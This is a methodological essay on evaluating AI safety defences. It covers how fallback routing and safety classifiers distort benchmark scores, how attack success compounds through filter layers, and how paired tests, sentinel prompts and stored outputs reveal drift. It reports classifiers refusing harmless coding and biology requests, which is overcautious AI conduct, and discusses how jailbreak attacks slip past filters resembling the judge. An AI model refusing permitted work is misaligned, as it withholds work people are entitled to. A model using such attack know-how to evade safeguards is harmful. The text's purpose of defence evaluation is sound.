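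Converting the percentages into numbers of tasks narrows down the cause. Sun and colleagues released 150 of their 1,490 tasks to the public, and the combined score of 22.0% is exactly 33 of those 150. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. If every task counts once as a pass or a fail, 101 is the only total up to 150 that gives all three percentages, with 23, 24 and 16 passes. The other 49 tasks would be 33% of the public set, close to the reported 35%. But a combined score of 33 passes would then need 10 passes among those 49, or 20.4%, and no whole number of passes out of 49 gives 17.6%.

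So the rates probably come from slightly different sets of tasks or from different runs. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* mentions two leaderboards, one of which leaves out tasks that need licensed software. The combined score may come from one leaderboard and the separate rates from the other, but this is a guess. The gap is only one or two tasks out of 150. GPT-5.5's lead was similarly small, at one task among the 101.

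A second difficulty is that Opus 4.8 sometimes took over a project that Fable 5 had begun, so 17.6% is not Opus 4.8's own success rate. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 could finish alone, a slightly smaller share. Fable 5's early work may have helped Opus 4.8 on the diverted tasks, or those tasks may have been easier. The samples are too small to tell.

Vals AI's results for the next version do fit the formula. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 79.03% if the 23 tasks out of 267 that needed a fallback count as failures. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 passes, so 16 of the 23 tasks succeeded with a fallback. A reader can then calculate a score that excludes all 23.

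| Scoring rule | Passes | Score | Whom it is useful to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count answers from the fallback | 227 of 267 | 85.0% | A customer with the fallback on |
| Count diverted tasks as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% | A customer without a fallback |
| Leave out diverted tasks | 211 of 244 | 86.5% | Someone studying the model on tasks it may do |

The last rule gives the highest score here, but it makes comparison with other models harder, because a model whose classifiers block the hardest tasks would benefit from leaving them out. A fair comparison would score every model on the same 244 tasks, as the evaluators of Agents' Last Exam did with the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

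The share of diverted work also depends on the unit. Artificial Analysis found a fallback on 8% of tasks, while Anthropic's estimate was under 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported instead that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. These percentages can't show whether the classifiers became less strict. Long tasks have a higher share because they involve more requests. If each request has an independent chance $q$ of being flagged, the chance that a task with $n$ requests is affected is

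$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=1\%$ and 40 requests, this is 33%, so a classifier that rarely interrupts a conversation can still affect a third of an agent's projects.

### Retests after the safeguards changed

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and brought it back in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor compares the two releases on its own benchmarks. The new classifier stopped harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8.

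| Test | June | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging from records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting software components | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Agents doing professional-services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The first two rows make up the software benchmark APEX-SWE, on which the average fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If Opus 4.8 was also about 20 points behind Fable 5's June score on debugging, the classifier must have rerouted nearly all the debugging tasks to cause the 19.3-point drop. A larger gap would require a smaller share, but still more than half unless the gap was at least about 39 points. These shares are estimates, because Mercor doesn't report how many tasks were rerouted. The steady result on professional work is evidence against a general decline in the model, but someone who saw only the new debugging score might have concluded that the model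 had got worse at debugging.

Anthropic also changed Fable 5's other safeguards without renaming the model. According to the revision list in the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic replaced the initial safeguard for frontier LLM development with one that hands requests to an Opus model. In August, it retuned the biology classifier, which at launch was meant to divert every biological topic. By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with the fewest false alarms. It describes Opus 5.5, whose biology classifiers are similar to Fable 5's, as usable for everyday health questions. A GPQA score from June that counts refusals as failures is therefore a poor guide to the later product, even if the weights stayed the same.

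The retuning didn't remove the difficulty for people who test models on biological work. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the newer version still refused many harmless tasks. On most of the company's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. These runs contain evidence of what the model can do, but pass-or-fail scoring treats them the same way as refusals at the start.

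### One model in two arrangements

Software around a model can raise its score as well as lower it. A *harness* is the program that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context. Suppose a model with the same weights scores 60% with a harness that drops the oldest steps and 90% with one that summarises them. The extra 30 points come from the harness. An evaluator who tests every model with the first harness treats all providers alike, but understates what a developer could achieve with the second.

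A dispute of this kind arose over ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI based its claim on runs with its latest API and two additional settings. François Chollet, who created the test, would allow settings that are available to all API users and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, but not harnesses built to solve it. The Decoder takes this as an admission that ARC Prize's own test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. Chollet accepts that different settings may make a comparison less equal, provided that evaluators report the settings and the cost. His rule is reasonable for measuring what customers can get, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

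Evaluators can also remove part of the system, as Sharma and colleagues did when they measured attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its classifiers. This kind of test shows what the model may do if the classifiers fail or the provider relaxes them for trusted customers.

Testing a model with its classifiers off gives little evidence of how often attacks on the public product succeed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes the same objection to testing Fable 5 without its safeguards, since the public can't use that version. But two models are hard to compare with the classifiers on, because a lower attack success rate might come from either the model or the classifiers. Members of the public can't switch the classifiers off, so they need the provider, or an evaluator with special access, to publish results for the same tasks with the classifiers on and off.

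### Attack success through several layers

For a defence, the equivalent of a blended score is the end-to-end attack success rate. Suppose a system has an input filter, a model and an output filter. Let $I$ mean that an attack passes the input filter, $M$ that the model then produces the forbidden material, and $O$ that this material passes the output filter. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{success})=P(I)\times P(M\mid I)\times P(O\mid I,M)$$

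The vertical bar means "given that". If half of the attacks pass the input filter, the model complies with 40% of those, and the output filter misses 10% of the forbidden answers, the result is $0.5\times0.4\times0.1=2\%$. Suppose a tester returns after an update and finds a rate of 6%. At least two different changes could have caused it:

| Change | Input filter | Model | Output filter | End-to-end rate |
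| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Weaker output filter | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Weaker input filter and more compliant model | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 6% |

A tester who sees only whether each attack succeeded can't tell the last two rows apart. Running more attacks would make the 6% more precise but wouldn't reveal its cause. The provider would need to repair a different part of the system in each case. A researcher who had proposed a new output filter would also want to know that it had worked equally well in the first and last rows.

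Each factor depends on what the earlier layers let through, so it isn't a fixed property of one component. In the first row, 50 of every 100 attacks reach the model, and it complies with 20. Suppose a looser input filter lets through 25 more attacks, all so blunt that the model refuses them. The model's compliance rate falls from 40% (20 of 50) to 27% (20 of 75), so the model looks safer even though it hasn't changed.

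If an API gives reasons for its refusals, a tester can estimate some of the factors. For example, a tester might run 1,000 attacks on the original system. A classifier blocks 500 before any text arrives, the model refuses 300, a classifier cuts off 180 answers, and 20 attacks succeed. The factors, meaning the share of remaining attacks that gets past each defence, are then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. On Anthropic's API, a tester can get roughly these counts from the refusal category and from whether text had begun to arrive. The defences are harder to separate if one classifier reads the request and the answer together, as some of Anthropic's do.

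A fallback gives the attacker another chance. In the same example, the classifiers blocked 680 requests. If the system sends all of these to a second model and 5% succeed there, the attacker gains 34 successes, and the end-to-end rate rises from 2% to 5.4%. More successful attacks would then come from the fallback than from the model named in the request. The fallback model's answers may be less dangerous because it is less capable, but a judge that records only success or failure would not capture this difference. A tester who left the fallback off would report 2% instead of 5.4%.

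### Filters that resemble the judge

The number of successes in this calculation also depends on which harmful answers the judge detects, which is why Rando and colleagues warn about output filters that resemble the judge. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers and the judge can detect 80 of them. An output filter that is a copy of the judge blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. The judge then misses the same 20, so the measured attack success rate is zero even though the attacker received 20 harmful answers.

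The result is very different if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. In the table, each filter screens the same 100 harmful answers.

| Output filter | Harmful answers that get through | Successes the judge counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the judge | 20 | 0 |
| Unrelated filter that catches 80% | 20 | 16 |
| Unrelated filter that catches 90% | 10 | 8 |

The copy looks best even though it lets through twice as many harmful answers as the last filter. If the judge misclassifies some harmless answers as harmful, the copy would remove those too, which would lower the measured success rate further and make the product less useful.

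A filter can share the judge's mistakes even when it isn't a copy of the judge, for example if researchers trained it on the judge's verdicts or built both on the same base model. Adaptive attacks can make this worse, because they search for answers that the filter accepts, and a similar judge is likely to accept them too. Rando and colleagues point out that judges are also open to attack. Human judges help because they make different mistakes, but people without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

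## How to benchmark a defence on a system that may change

In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot on a hosted model and wants to add its own filter to check both requests and answers. In March, before installing the filter, its testers send 200 attack prompts, and 40 succeed. In June they send the same prompts with the filter on, and 16 succeed. The attack success rate has fallen by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 18.7), so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

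The testers then switch the filter off and send the prompts once more, still in June.

| | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter off | 40 of 200 (20%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Filter on | Not tested | 16 of 200 (8%) |

Most of the improvement happened without the filter:

$$20\%-8\%=(20\%-9\%)+(9\%-8\%)$$

Eleven points came from a change between March and June, and the filter accounts for 1. For two independent samples of $n$ attacks with success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the 95% interval is

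$$(p_0-p_1)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

For the two June runs, this gives an interval of about −4.5 to 6.5 points, so the filter may help moderately, do nothing or make matters slightly worse. The interval for the 12-point difference was also correct, but it allowed only for chance, not for a change in the system.

The filter may still be effective. If the provider strengthened its own safeguards in the spring, they may now stop the same attacks as the filter. The filter might have prevented most of the 40 successful attacks in March, but the company can no longer find out because it didn't test the filter then.

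### Deciding what the claim is about

Before sending any prompts, the testers should write down what they want to claim, because this determines what they have to hold constant.

| Subject of the claim | Example | What has to stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model | These weights resist 90% of the attacks | Weights, chat template, number format |
| A defence | The filter halves the number of successful attacks | Everything except the filter |
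| A dated system | On 12 June, the product let through 9% of the attacks | The system, for as long as the test lasts |

The checklist that Michaelov and colleagues propose for papers begins with a similar question. Authors must say whether any main result depends on a model behaving the same way beyond the test. They can answer no if they claim only that one system did something once. But calling a model "vulnerable", or attributing any other trait to it, implies a broader claim.

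*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to set out their objective, outcome measures and hypotheses in advance, ideally in a written protocol. For a defence, the protocol should also fix the attack list, the number of attempts per attack, the judge and the smallest improvement worth having. It should say how the testers will count timeouts and empty answers, because testers who decide this after seeing the results could choose the rule that gives the result they want.

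### An open model as a control

The testers should also put the filter around an open-weight model on their own machines and attack it on the same days. In the example, the results might be:

| | March, filter off | June, filter off | June, filter on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted system | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| Open model | 31% | 30% | 14% |

The open model's rate without the filter hardly changed, so the attack scripts and the judge probably worked as they had in March, and the 11-point fall came from the hosted system. If both rates had fallen by 11 points, the testers would have had to suspect their own software or the judge first. The last column shows that the filter does stop attacks on a model with no other safeguards. Another team can reproduce the open model's results even after the hosted system changes again.

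An open model is a good control only if the testers keep exactly the same copy. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks of how LLMs respond to people with mental-health problems. Three of the open-weight models behaved differently from those in one of the original studies, with some scores differing by more than a point on a five-point scale. The researchers asked the original team where it had obtained the models but got no reply. Testers should therefore store the model files and publish a cryptographic hash of them, along with the software version, chat template and number format.

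The control model's attack success rate also needs room to rise or fall. If almost every attack succeeded, or almost none did, a fault in the test software would go unnoticed.

### Testing both versions in the same hours

Even two tests in the same week may not be comparable. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the same snapshot, settings and prompt. Regular patterns, consistent with daily and weekly rhythms, accounted for about 20% of the variation in performance. A tester who ran the undefended version on Monday morning and the defended one on Saturday night could mistake such a rhythm for an effect of the defence. The study covered only one task on one model, and attack success rates may not follow the same pattern, but protecting a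 test against such rhythms takes almost no effort.

The testers shuffle the 200 attacks and send each one to both versions within a minute or two, choosing at random which version gets it first. They spread the requests over several days and different times of day. If the provider updates the system halfway through, the update affects both versions about equally. If they had finished the undefended runs before starting the defended ones, the update would have looked like an effect of the filter. They also record the time of each request so that they can analyse the results before and after a suspected change separately.

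Each attack should start a new conversation, with any memory feature off. McKinney and colleagues recommend single-turn API calls with no carried-over context, so that one case can't influence the next. An attack that takes several turns needs the history of its own conversation, without any from other attacks. Testers should also keep the temperature and other settings constant.

Random order also helps if the provider reacts to the forbidden requests by tightening its rules for the testers' account. If both versions use the same account, the stricter rules affect both. Those rules may still lower both success rates and leave less for the filter to prevent, so the testers should compare results from the first and last days.

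### Comparing the results prompt by prompt

Sending the same attacks to both versions also allows a more precise analysis. Comparing scores from different prompts can mislead, as Sarkar's measurements of how consistently open models describe the structure of a prompt show. One MiniMax model scored 0.96 on three prompts, and another scored 0.70 on six. Only two prompts were common to both, and both models scored perfectly on those two.

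In the June runs, let $b$ be the number of attacks that succeeded only with the filter off, and $c$ the number that succeeded only with it on. The difference in success rates and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The totals of 18 and 16 fix $b-c$ at 2, but they don't determine $b+c$. The same two totals can therefore lead to different intervals:

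| Succeeded both times | Only with filter off ($b$) | Only with filter on ($c$) | 95% interval, in points | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | −3.2 to 5.2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 17 | 15 | −4.5 to 6.5 | 0.86 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which ignores attacks that had the same result both times. If the filter made no difference, each remaining attack would be equally likely to count towards $b$ or $c$. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses the test to compare two models on the same words, and explains that it has more power than an unpaired test because it accounts for each item's difficulty.

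Pairing still doesn't show that the filter works here. The interval in the first row is narrow but only approximate, because it depends on two attacks whose outcomes changed. If the filter had no effect, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. At least six attacks would have to change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

With a slightly better filter, pairing could determine whether the difference is statistically significant. If only 10 attacks succeeded with the filter on, the difference would be 4 points, and the interval for independent samples would run from −1 to 9. But if all 10 had also succeeded with the filter off, then $b=8$ and $c=0$, the paired interval would run from 1.3 to 6.7, and the p-value would be 0.008.

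The testers should read any answers that count towards $c$. Most will probably be due to chance, but a defence that rewrites a prompt can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and unpaired comparisons and for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. Detecting a real fall from 9% to 8% four times out of five would take about 12,000 attacks per version with independent samples. With pairing, about 800 would be enough in the best case, when the filter never lets through an attack that would otherwise have failed. Testers should know before they start that a benchmark of 200 attacks can't reliably detect a 1-point improvement.

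### Repeated runs are not new prompts

Because answers vary at random, the testers should send each attack several times. However, five runs of 200 attacks are not equivalent to 1,000 different attacks. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same prompt, the standard error with $n$ prompts and $r$ runs of each is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}}$$

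More runs per prompt reduce only the second term. In the extreme case where each attack either always works or never does, repeating it adds no information, and treating ten runs per prompt as independent would give a standard error about 3.2 times too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

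A simple way to calculate the interval is to resample by prompt, a form of the bootstrap. The computer draws 200 attacks at random from the 200 in the test, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of each chosen attack and recalculates the difference between the results with the filter on and off. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If the list includes several rewordings of the same harmful goal, the computer should draw goals instead of single attacks and keep every rewording of each, because rewordings tend to succeed or fail together.

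### How firm a ranking is

Papers that compare several defences usually rank them in a table, and readers remember the ranking. Sarkar ranked eight open models by the average overlap between the structures that a model found in repeated runs, where 1 means complete agreement. To check this ranking, he drew a new set of prompts 10,000 times, scored every model on each set, and counted how often each one kept its place.

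| Place and model | Prompts | Score | Kept its place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2. gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3. mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 4. ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 5. gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6. minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7. qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8. gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

Only the bottom place in the ranking is firm, so the table shows which model is least consistent but not which is most consistent. Sarkar recommends sorting the models in such a table into three groups: clearly reproducible, clearly not reproducible, and undetermined. Most of his models are undetermined. He calls requiring a model to keep its exact rank a strict test, because a model that moves by one place may still be far ahead of most others.

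The ranking also depended on which result he used for prompts measured in more than one campaign, a choice he had not recorded at first. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models, and one model moved from sixth place to fourth. The share of cases in which all runs agreed was 27.6% under one rule and 20.5% under the other. A benchmark of defences should state such rules in advance and publish the results under the main alternatives.

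Comparing many defences also raises the chance of false positives. Eight entries allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if all eight were equally good. When *evalci* corrected a public comparison of several models for this, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends paired analysis to any number of models. He tested the method on six open models and 1,497 shared questions, and found that claims about which of two models is better are reliable only when the analysis accounts for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

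Resampling measures uncertainty from the choice of prompts but can't account for drift, because every resample uses answers from the same dates. To find out whether a ranking of defences holds after the system changes, testers have to repeat the comparison later.

### Sentinel prompts and retests

Between full tests, the testers can watch for changes with a small set of fixed *sentinel prompts*. Harmless prompts may not reveal a new safeguard classifier, so the set also needs prompts that trigger safeguards. One workable set has ten harmless prompts, ten that the system refuses about half the time, and ten that it nearly always blocks. If the API gives refusal categories, the last ten should cover as many as possible. The testers send each prompt ten times at the start and end of every session.

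Suppose a benchmark has ten borderline prompts, and the system refuses one of them five times out of ten in March and nine times out of ten in June. This difference alone could easily be chance (p = 0.14). But suppose the system refuses all ten prompts more often in June. If nothing had changed, the probability that all ten refusal rates would move in the same direction is only about 0.2%.

The three groups can also hint at what changed. If only refusals change, the cause may be a change to a safeguard or to the model's safety training. If the answers to harmless prompts change too, the cause is more likely to be new weights, a new system prompt or new serving software. These patterns aren't proof, and the provider may also have changed how it treats a topic that the set doesn't cover.

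The testers should keep the sentinels separate from the benchmark and private while they are in use. Publishing a hash of the sentinel list at the start lets the testers prove later that they didn't alter it. They should also ask the provider for permission before repeating forbidden requests.

A shift in the sentinels is a good reason to repeat the whole test, with and without the defence. The testers should also repeat it on a fixed schedule, perhaps after one month and again after three, in case the sentinels do not detect a change. These dated results show readers whether the defence still adds anything to the provider's own protection.

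### Layers, harmless requests and adaptive attacks

The filter in the example has an input check and an output check, and the testers can try each alone on the open model. Suppose that of 200 attacks in June, 60 succeed with no filter, 30 with only the input check, 32 with only the output check, and 28 with both. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 16 attacks would get past both ($60\times\frac{30}{60}\times\frac{32}{60}$). Since 28 do, the checks mostly stop the same attacks, and the company might save money by using only one.

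On the hosted system, testers can switch off their own filter and perhaps the fallback, but not the provider's classifiers. They should test with the fallback on and off where possible, and record which layer stopped each request if the API reports it.

The testers also need to send harmless requests to both versions, again in pairs and in random order. Beyer and colleagues point out that this takes relatively few queries, because each request needs only one answer, whereas an attack may need many attempts. They recommend requests that sound dangerous but clearly aren't, such as how to stab a balloon. A request for a sample phishing email is less suitable, because developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should provide it. XSTest is a widely used collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but Beyer and colleagues consider it too small. They suggest extending it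 or using 1,306 similar examples from a newer set called CoCoNot.

A benchmark needs many harmless requests because a tolerable refusal rate is very low. If a system refuses none of $n$ harmless requests, the 95% upper limit for its true refusal rate is roughly $3/n$. With 200 requests this is 1.5%, and with 1,306 it is 0.23%. Anthropic reported refusing 0.05% of customer traffic with its latest classifiers, and confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 requests with no refusals. The requests should also resemble what customers ask, since a filter for chemical weapons may work well in general but still refuse harmless requests from chemists.

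If testers choose 200 attack prompts because each worked once in March, some will have worked by luck, and the success rate will fall in June even if the system hasn't changed. They should therefore discard the results they used to choose the prompts and run the prompts again in March to get a baseline success rate.

The testers also need adaptive attacks. The same attackers should spend the same effort on the defended and undefended versions, or the comparison will measure effort as well as protection. They can develop their methods on half of the harmful goals and report results on the other half. Adaptive attacks can be expensive. PAIR, an automated attack in which one LLM rewrites prompts for another, needs up to 60 answers from the target for each goal, according to Beyer and colleagues. For 200 goals and two versions, that means up to 24,000 requests to the target, and as many again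 to each of the attacking model and the judge.

A search of this size can take days, and the provider may change the system in that time. When the search ends, the testers should replay the best attacks on both versions in random order within a few hours. They should report these results separately from those of the fixed list. A later retest needs a new search as well as the old attacks.

### When the judge changes

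The judge can also change or become unavailable. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed in both March and June, and the judge never labels a harmless answer harmful. If it detects 95% of the harmful answers in March but only 70% after an update, the measured success rate falls from 19% to 14%, even though the system under test has not changed.

Sprigler and colleagues show how large such effects can be. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, two closed models that had judged the benchmark MentalChat16K, were no longer available, so the team used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead and gave them identical answers to score. Both new judges were stricter on nearly every measure. Scores for empathy and active listening fell the most, while scores for safety and open-mindedness changed less. By contrast, when the team repeated another benchmark with its original judge, GPT-4o, and the same models under test, the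 results were nearly identical.

The smaller change in safety scores is mildly encouraging for research on attacks, but the study's comparison of two judge models is not. Sprigler and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model, Llama 3.3, score the same answers from 22 models. The judges broadly agreed about which models were strong and which were weak, but their absolute scores differed widely. Gemini gave one model 4.39 out of 10 for safety, and Llama gave it 8.86. With a pass mark of 5 for overall quality, Gemini would have failed 11 models and Llama only one. An attack success rate depends on a similar pass mark, so a rate from one judge shouldn't be compared with a rate from another.

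Testers should store every answer and rescore them all with an open judge whose weights they keep. In the example, they would run this judge on the March and June answers together, with the same prompt, threshold and software. If the 11-point fall disappeared, the original judge would be the likely cause.

A fixed open judge still makes errors, even though they don't change over time, so testers should check a sample of answers by hand for each version of the system. If a provider is about to retire a closed judge, testers should score the same batch of answers with both the old judge and its replacement, so that later readers can see how the two differ.

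### What to publish

Small omissions can prevent a replication. When Lalonde and colleagues repeated a study of code repair, they had to drop one of its four research questions. The original experiment had used 100 tasks chosen at random from 230, and neither the list of chosen tasks nor the tests for them were public. A report on a defence should include at least the following:

| Item | Why a later reader needs it |
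| --- | --- |
| Model name requested, name returned, and host | To see whether an alias moved or another host added filters |
| Time of every request, region and account type | To relate results to known changes and special policies |
| System prompt, temperature, seed, reasoning settings, token limit and timeout | To send the same request |
| Stop reasons, refusal categories, errors, and the model that answered | To separate refusals, blocks, fallbacks and technical failures |
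| An identifier for each prompt, with the result of every run | To repeat the paired analysis and the resampling |
| Raw outputs, including partial ones | To score them again with another judge |
| The judge's version, prompt and threshold, and the results of hand checks | To find out whether the judge caused a difference |
| Details of the defence and the attack budget | To rebuild the defence and give new attackers the same chance |

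Token limits can distort a result. Sarkar sent one prompt to eleven models with a limit of 1,500 tokens, and eight failed to return a valid answer. All eight succeeded with a limit of 8,000. Sprigler and colleagues also found that some models used much of their token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned incomplete or empty answers. In a test of attacks, a judge would probably count an empty answer as safe, so a low limit can make a model look robust when it only ran out of tokens.

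Existing checklists cover parts of this list. The one from Michaelov and colleagues is most useful for catching claims that are too broad. Its second question is whether a system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to check. For systems available only through a chat product or API, the answer is generally no, unless the provider guarantees that the whole system, including its filters, stays the same. If the answer is no, authors must justify using the system. Those studying a commercial defence could argue that attackers face the deployed system. The third question is whether the available information supports the claim, and the standard is higher for explaining why a model behaves as it does than for reporting a benchmark score.

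McKinney and colleagues recommend two medical checklists, TRIPOD-LLM for studies of LLMs in general and FLAIR for radiology, and suggest using them both to design a study and to write it up. Their own advice to use a locked model version is sound, but testers of a closed model can usually get at most a dated snapshot. Sarkar's recommendations are closest to what a benchmark of defences needs. He asks for raw outputs, a date for every measurement, the source of each figure in a table, and the stability of any ranking. Research on attacks also needs the attack budget, the refusal categories and the share of answers that came from the fallback, none of which are included in his list or the one from Michaelov and colleagues.

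### Releasing the attack prompts

Publishing all prompts and outputs would make results easiest to check, but it could also give readers a working jailbreak and the dangerous instructions it produced. JailbreakBench publishes attack prompts, while MLCommons withholds them. Testers can choose either policy for each type of material.

Testers can publish the harmless requests, the analysis code and a table of results that identifies each attack by a number instead of its text. Anyone can then repeat McNemar's test, resample the attacks and check the ranking without seeing the attacks themselves. The table should group rewordings of the same goal and give each goal's general category. Testers can also publish a hash of each prompt so that researchers who later receive the text can confirm that it is the original. They should add a secret random string to each prompt before hashing it, because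 otherwise an outsider could confirm a guess at a short prompt.

An institution other than the provider can share the attack texts and harmful outputs with researchers who show that they need them and can store them securely. The most dangerous outputs may not be worth keeping once several people have recorded their verdicts on them. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to store in many countries.

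Testers who find a working attack on a live product should report it to the provider before publishing it. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, such as 90 days, before they publish a flaw, and the same practice would suit jailbreaks. The report may lead the provider to change the system, so testers should finish their paired runs before reporting if that takes only a few days, but they should report a serious vulnerability without delay, even if this disrupts the experiment.

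Publishing attacks on open models requires more caution because nobody can repair every copy of the weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a provider can block a published attack on its own service. Delaying publication gives developers time to improve the next version but does little for the copies in use. If the model can give dangerous help, testers might publish the general method and withhold the exact attack strings.

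### After the system has gone

If the provider in the example withdraws the hosted system in September, the stored answers still prove that particular attacks once worked. They also support the claim that, in June, 18 of 200 attacks succeeded without the filter and 16 succeeded with it. Other researchers can recalculate the interval or use a different judge on the same answers.

Researchers can also rerun the tests on the open model, try new attacks on it and compare the filter with later filters. The results give direct evidence about how the filter works with those weights, and indirect evidence about how it might work on other systems.

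They can no longer try a new attack on the withdrawn system, extend the sample or find out whether a better search would have broken the filter. They also can't recover information that nobody recorded, which may include whether the provider's classifier blocked a prompt or the model refused it. The cause of the 11-point fall between March and June may also remain unknown unless the provider publishes its own records.
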